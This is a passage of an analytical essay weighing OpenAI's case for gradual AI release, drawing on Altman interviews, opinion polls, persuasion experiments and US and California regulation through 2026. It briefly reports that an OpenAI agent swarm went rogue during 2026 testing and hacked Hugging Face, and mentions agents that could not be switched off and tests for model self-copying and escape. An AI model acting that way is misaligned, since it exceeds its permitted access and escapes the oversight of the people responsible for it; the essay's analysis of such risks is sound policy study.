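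In a 2023 Atlantic profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Altman said OpenAI could have gone on building in its own offices for "five more years" and would have ended up with something jaw-dropping. He found the effect on an unprepared public "deeply unpleasant to imagine". A few lines later, the profile's writer says that ChatGPT "was a way of serving notice". This treats ChatGPT as a kind of warning, which goes further than anything the profile quotes Altman as saying about it. The profile also opens with Altman describing a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built and would never release, so the public could read about that system but not try it.

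In 2024, Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "AI and surprise don't go together," according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. OpenAI had talked publicly about GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of building in secret until GPT-5, and Altman thought this had made the world take AGI seriously before anyone had to make a rushed decision. Fridman replied that from the outside the progress still looked like a series of leaps. Altman accepted this, said that OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark", and wondered whether it should release its models in even smaller steps, though he didn't know what that would mean in practice.

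In these interviews, the alternative to gradual release is either secrecy or a sudden launch. The same is true of a 2023 New York Times profile excerpted by apicciano (2023) in *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview*, where Altman argued that gradual sharing was safer than developing and testing the technology entirely behind closed doors and then releasing it in full. But OpenAI could also have kept a strong system in the laboratory while publishing what the system could do, demonstrating it in public and letting outside experts test it. Gradual release may well prepare people better than secrecy does without preparing them better than this approach would.

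Altman told TIME in 2023 that OpenAI had a responsibility to educate policymakers and the public about what it thought was happening and might happen, "and to put technology out into the world so people can see it". He thus treated warnings and releases as parts of the same job. His later remark in *Ten years* about letting people form intuitions comes closer to implying that use can teach something that explanation can't. He doesn't argue in any of these places that warnings fail. A reasonable reading of his position is that experience teaches better than abstract warnings, but he has mostly left that claim implicit.

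### The leaders' case against alarm

Altman thinks people who sound the alarm about AI get the danger wrong. At the StrictlyVC event he said that "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what AGI will be like. In the same answer he said that it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety and alignment work, and that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse than about an AI that wakes up and decides to be evil. According to the New York Times profile, he credited effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, with alerting the industry to the dangers of AI but thought they exaggerated them. He told TIME that people were "much smarter and savvier than a lot of the so-called experts think".

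The remark about safety thinkers is about their psychology and gives no reason to think their forecasts are wrong. Altman made a better argument to Fridman, that people give too much weight to risks that would make a good film climax and too little to harms that build up slowly. Air pollution has killed far more people than nuclear reactors have, but most people would worry more about living next to a reactor than next to a coal plant. If alarm about AI works the same way, dramatic warnings could leave people badly prepared for the ordinary harms. There is some experimental evidence on this claim.

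On stage at a G20 summit in North Carolina in September 2026, Altman told Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, "We are the pragmatic centrists," as reported in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. He wanted OpenAI to describe the future accurately and to avoid both "blind optimism" and "doomerism", a dismissive word for the belief that AI will probably end in catastrophe. Just before he addressed the summit, he told Axios that he didn't want to go "too doomer" and that things had "gone better than people thought".

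Whether a position is centrist depends on what other people believe, so the label is not much help in deciding whether the position is true. People who think the chance of catastrophe is high could be right, as could those who think it is tiny. The track record is a stronger argument. It counts against anyone who expected disaster from systems like GPT-3 or ChatGPT, but much less against people whose fears were always about AI that can outwit its makers, because OpenAI had not released anything of that kind.

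### Public opinion since 2021

If successive releases teach the public about AI, public opinion should show some sign of it. Since before ChatGPT existed, Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the whole series up to June 2026, when 3,488 adults answered and the margin of error was ±1.8 percentage points.

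The table adds two other Pew measures. The first is the share of adults who have heard or read a lot about AI. Its first two figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023), and the later ones come from Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. The second is the share who use ChatGPT, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), whose latest survey reached 5,119 adults in February 2026.

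| Date of the concern question | More concerned | More excited | Heard a lot about AI | Use ChatGPT (same year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | – | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 26% | – |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 33% | 18% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 40% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 34% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | – | 44% |

Pew worded the concern question differently in 2021 and changed the ChatGPT question in 2026, so the first and last steps are less certain than the others.

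The December 2022 survey is a fairly good baseline because it took place about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Over the next eight months, the share of mostly concerned adults rose by 14 points, by far the largest change in the series. Most of that rise probably did not come from using ChatGPT, since only 18 per cent of adults had tried it in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), a survey of 11,201 adults, also found that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard only a little. The second group made up more than half the public and presumably included few keen users.

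Most of these people must have learned about AI from news and conversation. The period included ChatGPT's rapid spread, the launch of GPT-4, an open letter asking for a pause, and the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman signed. Releases and warnings reached the public together, so nobody can separate their effects with this data. OpenAI could fairly reply that the warnings would have had a much smaller audience without ChatGPT. TIME similarly wrote in 2023 that the biggest legacy of the two systems might be prompting people to imagine what came next. I think that's plausible, but it supports making AI's abilities visible, which a company can do without giving the system to everyone.

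After 2023, the share of adults who use ChatGPT more than doubled, awareness kept climbing and the systems became much better, but concern stayed between 50 and 52 per cent for three years.

Although the total has been steady, concern has kept rising among young adults. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that concern among adults under 30 rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 42 per cent in 2023 and 55 per cent in 2026, while among older adults most of the rise came in the first two years. Younger people also use AI more. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57 per cent of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Adults under 30 were also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society, and they were as likely to think that chatbots hurt their own creativity as that chatbots help it. People who use a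 chatbot every week are well placed to notice an effect on their creativity, and this may be the best example in the polls of people learning about a harm by experience.

Young adults' other worries seem less likely to come from using AI. By June 2026, 73 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61 per cent two years earlier. They may have reached that conclusion by using a chatbot to write a report, but they could also have reached it by reading the news or looking for a first job.

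Gallup's surveys with Bentley University come closer to measuring what people know. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70 per cent of Americans called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64 per cent in 2024. They still thought AI did worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving, medical advice and financial advice. The share who thought AI was worse fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. The share who thought it was better hardly changed, except for help with homework, where it rose from 26 to 29 per cent.

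These changes go in the direction Altman's argument predicts, but they're small for a period that began around the release of GPT-4 and included o1 and GPT-5. They also fit with OpenAI's admission in November 2025 that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Some respondents may have accurately judged the free product on their phones without learning what the best systems could do.

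Gallup's results on harm have moved less steadily than Pew's. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 55 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives and 34 per cent expected more good. Quinnipiac also asked how much AI currently affected their day-to-day life. The share who answered "a lot" was 21 per cent in both April 2025 and March 2026, while "not at all" rose slightly, from 14 to 17 per cent.

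### Why the calm of AI users proves little

People who use AI a lot are much more relaxed about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,090 US adults by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in November 2025. The differences between groups were large:

| Personal use of AI | Trust its information at least somewhat | Expect AI to make society worse |
|---|---|---|
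| Daily | 80% | 31% |
| Weekly | 73% | 47% |
| Occasional | 56% | 63% |
| Never | 20% | 65% |

NORC suggested that familiarity appears to build confidence. It may, but people who already like and trust AI are also more likely to start using it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 per cent of users and 60 per cent of non-users worry about AI, and that users make up 20 per cent of the public. Overall worry is then 56 per cent (8 users and 48 non-users out of every 100 people). If users grow to 60 per cent of the public, someone who thinks that use causes the difference will expect the two rates to stay the same and overall worry to fall to 48 per cent (24 users and 24 non-users).

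That forecast requires eight people in every hundred to stop worrying. If using AI doesn't change anyone's mind, and calmer people just started using it first, then the same 56 people worry at the end as at the beginning. If the newcomers are typical of the non-users they came from, 24 of the 40 worry, and the rate among users rises from 40 to about 53 per cent. A poll of users alone would show worry rising even though nobody had changed their mind. The original 20-point gap between users and non-users fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is true.

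In NORC's survey, about 48 per cent of all AI users expect AI to make society worse, against 65 per cent of people who have never used it. ChatGPT use grew by 26 points between 2023 and 2026. If using AI caused the whole gap of about 17 points, this growth should have lowered public concern by about four points, but Pew's measure of concern was 52 per cent in both years. The two organisations asked different questions, so I wouldn't rely heavily on this comparison. It does suggest either that most of the difference existed before people started using AI, or that using it reduced concern while something else, perhaps news about jobs, raised it by about the same amount.

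Other surveys have the same limits. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' level of concern about AI was associated with whether they had used a chatbot, but also with their gender, general trust in science and support for the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until it has good evidence of safety. Some of these are settled traits that people had long before ChatGPT.

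*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) bears more directly on catastrophic risk, because it surveyed the public about possible future AI systems that have experiences. Frequent users of generative AI were less likely to think such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without experiences, and more likely to oppose discouraging or banning them, even after controlling for age, gender, religiosity and political views. The study can't show that use caused these views. If it did, that would be a problem for OpenAI's argument, because using today's chatbots would be making people less worried about a very different kind of machine.

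### Experiments with warnings

Experiments avoid the selection problem by assigning people to groups at random. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most informative ones on warnings, three online studies with 10,800 participants in total, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the result.

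People who read the existential headlines became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first study and 0.25 higher in the third. The effect was weaker on a 10-point scale, where it was not statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses. Reading a few headlines therefore changed people's views only slightly, and respondents still rated the existential risks as less likely than the immediate ones, whichever headlines they had read.

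The experiments also bear on Altman's complaint about theatrical risks. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that reading about extinction made people care less about the immediate harms. In the first study, it made them rate AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that these results from individual readers leave open whether such warnings distract the institutions that set agendas and allocate funding.

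A longer and richer warning appears to have much more effect, though the evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on AI and extinction, which included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if developers build advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The people who knew least beforehand changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if they were learning. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and their median estimate was already very high before the talk. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome like extinction from human-level AI at 5 per cent.

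The main weakness of warnings may be that their effect fades. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions straight after the reading and reported no later follow-up, and neither did the Harvard survey. Research on other kinds of persuasion suggests that much of the effect would fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political topics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation. By then, 14 per cent of the AI's effect was left, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

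Neither study was about warnings of AI risk, and a warning repeated in the news may have a more lasting effect than a single conversation. Still, this is the best argument available for Altman's side, because someone who uses a chatbot every day encounters the technology repeatedly, while a headline takes only a minute to read.

### Experiments with use

Experiments on what people learn from using AI are scarcer. The closest to a clean one is *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), which randomly gave people on a social platform different AI tools and asked them before and after whether AI-generated content is reliable and whether governments should regulate AI to prevent misuse. In at least one of these comparisons, none of the four tools changed answers by a statistically significant amount. A short trial on a social platform is a weak version of what Altman has in mind, but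 he would presumably have hoped for some effect.

*Safety Nudges* (2026), one of two experiments that year to combine use with warnings, showed people warnings about AI risks while they were using a chatbot. Participants came to see the chatbot's answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in AI systems stayed largely intact. Afterwards, 27 of the 45 described themselves as more cautious or less trusting when they used a chatbot without the warnings, and 5 noticed no lasting change. Participants learned mostly about particular answers and didn't draw the general conclusion about AI that OpenAI's argument needs.

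In the other study, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their beliefs, and some of them read a general warning first. As the title indicates, the warning helped protect them. This is a small but direct piece of evidence against the idea that people learn what they need just by using the technology, since everyone in the study talked with the persuasive chatbot and those who had read the warning coped better. The finding also bears on accidental persuasion, which Altman has named as one of his larger worries.

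*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports the experiment most favourable to learning by experience, though the dangers it tested weren't AI risks. One involved science funding and the other the cybersecurity of satellites, and both were distant. Some participants worked with an AI to write a simulated episode in which the danger affected their own lives, others read a text by an expert, and a third group wrote about something unrelated. The simulation made the danger feel closer than the expert's text did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one study and 0.38 in the other, enough to move an average person in the expert-text group to about the 64th or 65th percentile of that group. The effect on policy opinions was less consistent. The simulation's effect was larger than the expert text's by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but by only 0.16 on science funding, where the simulation didn't differ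 significantly from the unrelated writing task.

This supports Altman's hunch that people respond more to what they have experienced than to what they have read. But here the experience was a simulation, which made the risk feel real without anyone having to damage a satellite or release anything dangerous. If that carries over to AI, governments or companies could give the public a vivid idea of a catastrophic risk without selling the relevant system, and a realistic simulation might even work better than a product, because it can depict dangers that the product doesn't yet have.

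No study here directly compares using AI with being warned about it. A proper test would randomly assign people to use a capable AI agent for a few weeks, to read or hear a good explanation of the risks, to do both, or to do neither. Several months later, researchers would ask them what they expected the next generation of systems to be able to do, then check the answers against what happened. Worry alone would be a poor measure, because people can be both worried and badly informed.

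### What a pleasant chatbot can't show

Even if that test came out in favour of use, it would not settle the harder question of whether people can learn about losing control of AI from systems they control quite easily. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42 per cent of US adults use chatbots to search for information and 25 per cent for entertainment, and that 38 per cent of employed adults use them for work tasks. Few of these activities involve leaving an AI to act by itself for long. Someone who does them every day can learn that chatbots are fluent, useful and sometimes wrong. They may also learn that the technology improves quickly, which is relevant to catastrophic risk. In the same survey, 63 per cent of adults thought AI was advancing too fast.

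A chatbot would probably be pleasant to use today whether or not its much stronger successors will be controllable. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of some future AI, and that today's chatbot had a 99 per cent chance of being pleasant if that future is safe and a 95 per cent chance if it isn't. Finding the chatbot pleasant should then lower the person's estimate from 10 per cent to about 9.6. A thousand more agreeable conversations with the same chatbot add very little, since they only confirm that it is pleasant. If users become much calmer than that, the experience has reassured them more than it should.

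The clearest recent sign of trouble with controlling AI came during testing in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ordinary ChatGPT users could not have discovered this by chatting. They learned of it from other people's reports, as people learn of most dangers. Altman told Axios that he wouldn't treat it as a single incident onto which "people can project all sorts of things". He preferred to base the case for caution on the speed of progress and on models becoming superhuman in many of their abilities.

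That reasoning is sensible, but the public can see much less of the evidence for it than he can. In the same week, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a memo about "sovereign agents", future AI systems that would not run in any single place where a person could switch them off. The memo is an abstract warning, and so was much of what Altman told Axios. He said to "take our word for it" that far more capable models were coming soon.

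## Whether gradual release gives governments and institutions time to act

Gradual release could still prepare society even if using ChatGPT teaches people little about catastrophic risk, because governments can act on dangers that most people haven't noticed. For that to happen, a release has to make a danger visible, officials and organisations have to respond, and their response has to be working before much stronger systems arrive. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A law that takes effect too late may still be useful, but it doesn't support OpenAI's argument.

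### What adaptation requires besides time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability, given that the ability exists and has already spread to some extent. Licensing, staged release and a chatbot's refusal to help with an attack all change the AI or people's access to it, so they aren't adaptation in this sense. Gradual release gives governments and institutions time to adapt, but they have to do the adapting themselves.

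A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so fewer attacks take place. It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who may open sensitive files, so fewer attacks succeed. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so a successful theft does less damage. Laws, testing bodies, defensive uses of AI and new habits in schools and firms can all help in these ways, but they depend on each other. For example, if a government laboratory discovers that a model is good at hacking, the discovery does little good if hospitals never update their software.

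Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies risks, chooses responses, puts them in place and measures whether they work. They call the capacity to keep this cycle going resilience, a term OpenAI adopted in late 2025. Public releases help mainly with identifying risks, because real use produces incidents. But societies often know about a danger and still do nothing, as they did for decades with smoking. According to the paper, action also requires a shared understanding across government, business and the public, institutions with enough money and technical skill, and often coordination between countries. Staged release is one of the paper's nine recommendations, made because it gives society more time.

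Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, calls the time available to act an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It runs from the first leading model with a dangerous ability until that ability is widely available. The gap closes because the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. She thinks something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

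Toner would use the buffer for big, urgent projects, such as helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their cybersecurity, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Society can also lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or by forecasting it earlier. Companies can do much of that forecasting before they launch a model, for instance by testing whether it helps novices make biological weapons.

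She doesn't claim that this will be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to loss of control, but their example is a society that hands more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. Rules requiring human approval could slow that down, but they would be much less useful against the indifferent machine Altman described in 2015, which wouldn't wait for approval.

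### What became of Altman's licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023, nine weeks after GPT-4 came out, Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee, where one senator read his 2015 sentence about the threat to humanity back to him. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also called for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and for audits by independent experts. Six days later he and his co-founders proposed an international equivalent in *Governance of superintelligence*.

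The early response to ChatGPT gives OpenAI's argument some support. Within six months, the chatbot had made AI prominent enough for a Senate hearing, where Altman told the senators what to build, but Congress never built it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Donald Trump rescinded that requirement on his first day in office in January 2025 (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In his 2023 essay, Altman assumes that society's adjustments add up from one release to the next, but a change of president undid the main federal response to the first wave of chatbots.

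Altman's view had also changed by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful systems would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

The states went further than Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't let the state stop a release. In the 34 months between ChatGPT's release and the signing, OpenAI launched GPT-4, o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

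It isn't clear how much those releases contributed to the law. SB 53 deals with disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage, and no chatbot had caused anything like that. Legislators were acting largely on experts' abstract warnings about future disasters, though ChatGPT probably helped those warnings get attention.

Schools moved faster. New York City's public schools restricted ChatGPT about five weeks after its release and dropped the restriction in May 2023. This is close to what Altman had in mind, and the schools could safely change course because a mistaken rule about homework does little lasting harm.

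The shortage of new law may not be a failure either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that drastic state action is enormously demanding. For example, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even that was only partly enforceable, and only because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. On this view, a government could sensibly decline to license AI. It would still need to address the dangers, and Toner, who is also sceptical of lasting controls on access, agrees.

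### The American arrangements of 2026

The federal government responded much more quickly in 2026. In April Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced a model called Mythos with striking hacking abilities. Officials drafted an executive order and invited technology executives to the Oval Office for the signing, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly led to the cancellation, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Some objected that the order would slow American companies in their race with China, and others feared that its voluntary review could become a licensing system. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

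Much of the full order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense. Agencies had 30 days to speed up the defence of federal computer systems, help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws.

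The rest of Trump's order concerns access to models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licences for new models.

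Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic disputed the decision but took the models offline until 1 July.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing officials the model and its launch plans. At their request, it began with a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI sent names to the government and officials gave feedback on them. Altman told his followers that the limited launch was "bad news", because the company had planned an open one. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such government control becoming the "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

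That complaint has some merit, because defenders can't use a model to find their own weaknesses if they don't have access to it. OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete one by itself. But the same complaint would apply to almost any system of approval before release, including the licensing agency Altman had asked for in 2023. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

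On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which cites Axios. The restriction had lasted twelve days, enough time for OpenAI to learn which safeguards were blocking legitimate users, one purpose it gave for the preview, and for outside experts to do some of the extra testing. A small hospital could hardly replace its old software in that time.

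| What prompted it | Response | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | New York City schools restrict it | About 5 weeks | Restriction dropped in May 2023 |
| ChatGPT | Biden's reporting requirement | 11 months | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| ChatGPT | California's SB 53 | 34 months | In force since January 2026 |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Trump's executive order | 2 months at most | Voluntary framework, still secret in October |
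| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Limited preview | None; it began at launch | Broad launch cleared after 12 days |

Five cases can't establish a rule, but the quick responses came from people who could act alone, and the one that needed a legislature took almost three years. The fast federal response of 2026 also began when a company announced what its model, Mythos, could do, and officials drafted an order without waiting for millions of people to use it. This favours testing systems and publishing the results at least as much as it favours releasing the systems.

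Acting quickly left the rules unclear. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may also share its models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two pieces aren't independent. But the complaint is common outside that progressive think tank. A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that the order would create an involuntary approval system, and considered the prediction confirmed within the month. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular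 companies without clear rules.

Critics worry most about favouritism, because a company that officials turn down cannot appeal or point to a published standard. The secrecy also makes it harder for others to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues thought a society needed shared understanding to respond well, and a state regulator, a European testing body or a water company learns little from a classified test. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them too. Even if the government made the right decisions about Mythos and GPT-5.6, it may have left everyone else no better prepared for the next model.

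### OpenAI's record on regulation

Adaptation also depends on companies letting it happen. OpenAI has publicly called for regulation since 2023, but it has several times resisted or tried to soften particular rules. A month after the Senate hearing, TIME reported that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk.

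In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California predecessor to SB 53 that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe. The company argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that such rules belonged at the federal level. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, said that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

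The next year, while legislators worked on SB 53, OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies satisfy state rules by following federal or European ones. Meanwhile, Greg Brockman used his own money, not OpenAI's, to help fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53.

By 3 June 2026 OpenAI's tone had changed. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said it supported measures including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill. It wanted Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI, to evaluate the most capable models. It also wanted a future comprehensive federal framework to override state laws on the same risks.

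A company can sincerely want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad, and OpenAI has been fairly consistent in preferring federal rules. But Congress hadn't passed any, and until it did, arguing for federal rules instead of state ones meant in practice arguing for fewer rules, whatever the intent.

OpenAI answered this criticism more directly on 9 September, a few days after launching GPT-6 Astra. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more Californian bills. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. One bill would require suppliers of synthetic genes to screen customers' orders, the kind of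 project Toner recommended. Another would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.

The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor's decision. Still, OpenAI revised its position after seeing what its newer models could do, which is some evidence for gradual release. Lehane also responded to the suspicion that large companies want rules to keep out small ones. He would apply the requirements to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier and exempt start-ups.

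In the same article, published nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, Lehane described a closing window in which to establish safeguards "before AI capabilities outpace the institutions responsible for governing them". If gradual release had been giving institutions enough time, OpenAI's policy chief would not have needed to warn them that it was running out.

### Altman's speech to the UN Security Council

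Two weeks later, on 23 September, Altman addressed the first Security Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said the two main dangers were that people might lose control of their future to AI and that AI might leave a small group with too much power. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, he told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 or 0.1 per cent, and that companies shouldn't train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

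He asked for common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge of them, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He wanted these standards to suit developers of both open and closed models and not to protect the companies already in the lead. He also asked for fast reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He said AI could not be democratic if "labs in San Francisco alone" made the biggest decisions.

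This would meet some of the needs that Bernardi and colleagues identified, especially shared information and coordination between countries. But Altman's 2023 proposal included a regulator that could take away a licence, and the reported proposals at the UN had no equivalent. In November 2025 OpenAI had compared shared standards between laboratories to building codes and fire standards, which work partly because an inspector can keep a dangerous building closed. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that when Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence on 30 November 2026, they again left open who would check that companies obeyed and what would happen if one didn't.

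The more immediate obstacle was the US government. OpenAI had just called on the United States to lead work on global technical standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). The day before Altman spoke, Trump told the UN that his country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. ABC News also reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for pacing progress at the frontier.

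More time would not have solved this problem, because Trump had heard the warnings, knew what the leading companies were asking for, and disagreed. Slower releases might only have postponed the same refusal. Gradual release can give a government information and a few extra years, but it can't make the government want to act.

### Altman's doubts about the pace

Altman has admitted that OpenAI might be moving too fast for people to adjust. On *The Tonight Show* in December 2025, he said he was worried about "the rate of change that's happening in the world right now" and that no other technology had ever spread so fast. He wanted people to have time to adapt and give their views, and added that "you could imagine us getting that wrong".

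OpenAI partly controls how quickly new models appear. Fore (2025), in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*, mentions that Altman had reportedly declared a "code red" the week before the article, to put more resources into improving ChatGPT as Google and other rivals caught up. It is hard for a company under that pressure to delay its next model until a legislature has finished responding to the last one.

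By August 2026 Altman was more relaxed, at least about the economy. He told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4, because he assumed organisations would reinvent themselves around new models almost as fast as the models improved. But they first had to change their software, compliance processes, budgets and staff responsibilities. He thought the delay was good because it would make the transition "smoother and slower", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported.

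Slow adoption helps workers, because a firm that takes five years to reorganise around AI gives its employees five years to find other work. But it also makes misuse more dangerous. A firm that is slow to adopt useful tools will probably be slow to adopt defensive ones too, while criminals don't need internal approval and can start using a new model the day they get hold of it.

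## What the company learns from releases, and who bears the mistakes

Schools, companies and legislatures adapt at their own pace, but OpenAI can change ChatGPT within hours. The company's claim that it learns from releases, by finding and fixing faults its testers missed, should therefore be easier to defend than its claims about the public and institutions. Altman usually adds the condition that the mistakes should happen while little is at stake.

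### What Altman means by low stakes

In an ABC News interview the day after GPT-4's launch in March 2023, Altman said that OpenAI couldn't do all its work in a lab and had to get its products into the world and "make our mistakes while the stakes are low", according to a machine transcript from Brigham Young University. He thought the company would avoid the more dangerous scenarios by applying the lessons to later systems in a "tight feedback loop".

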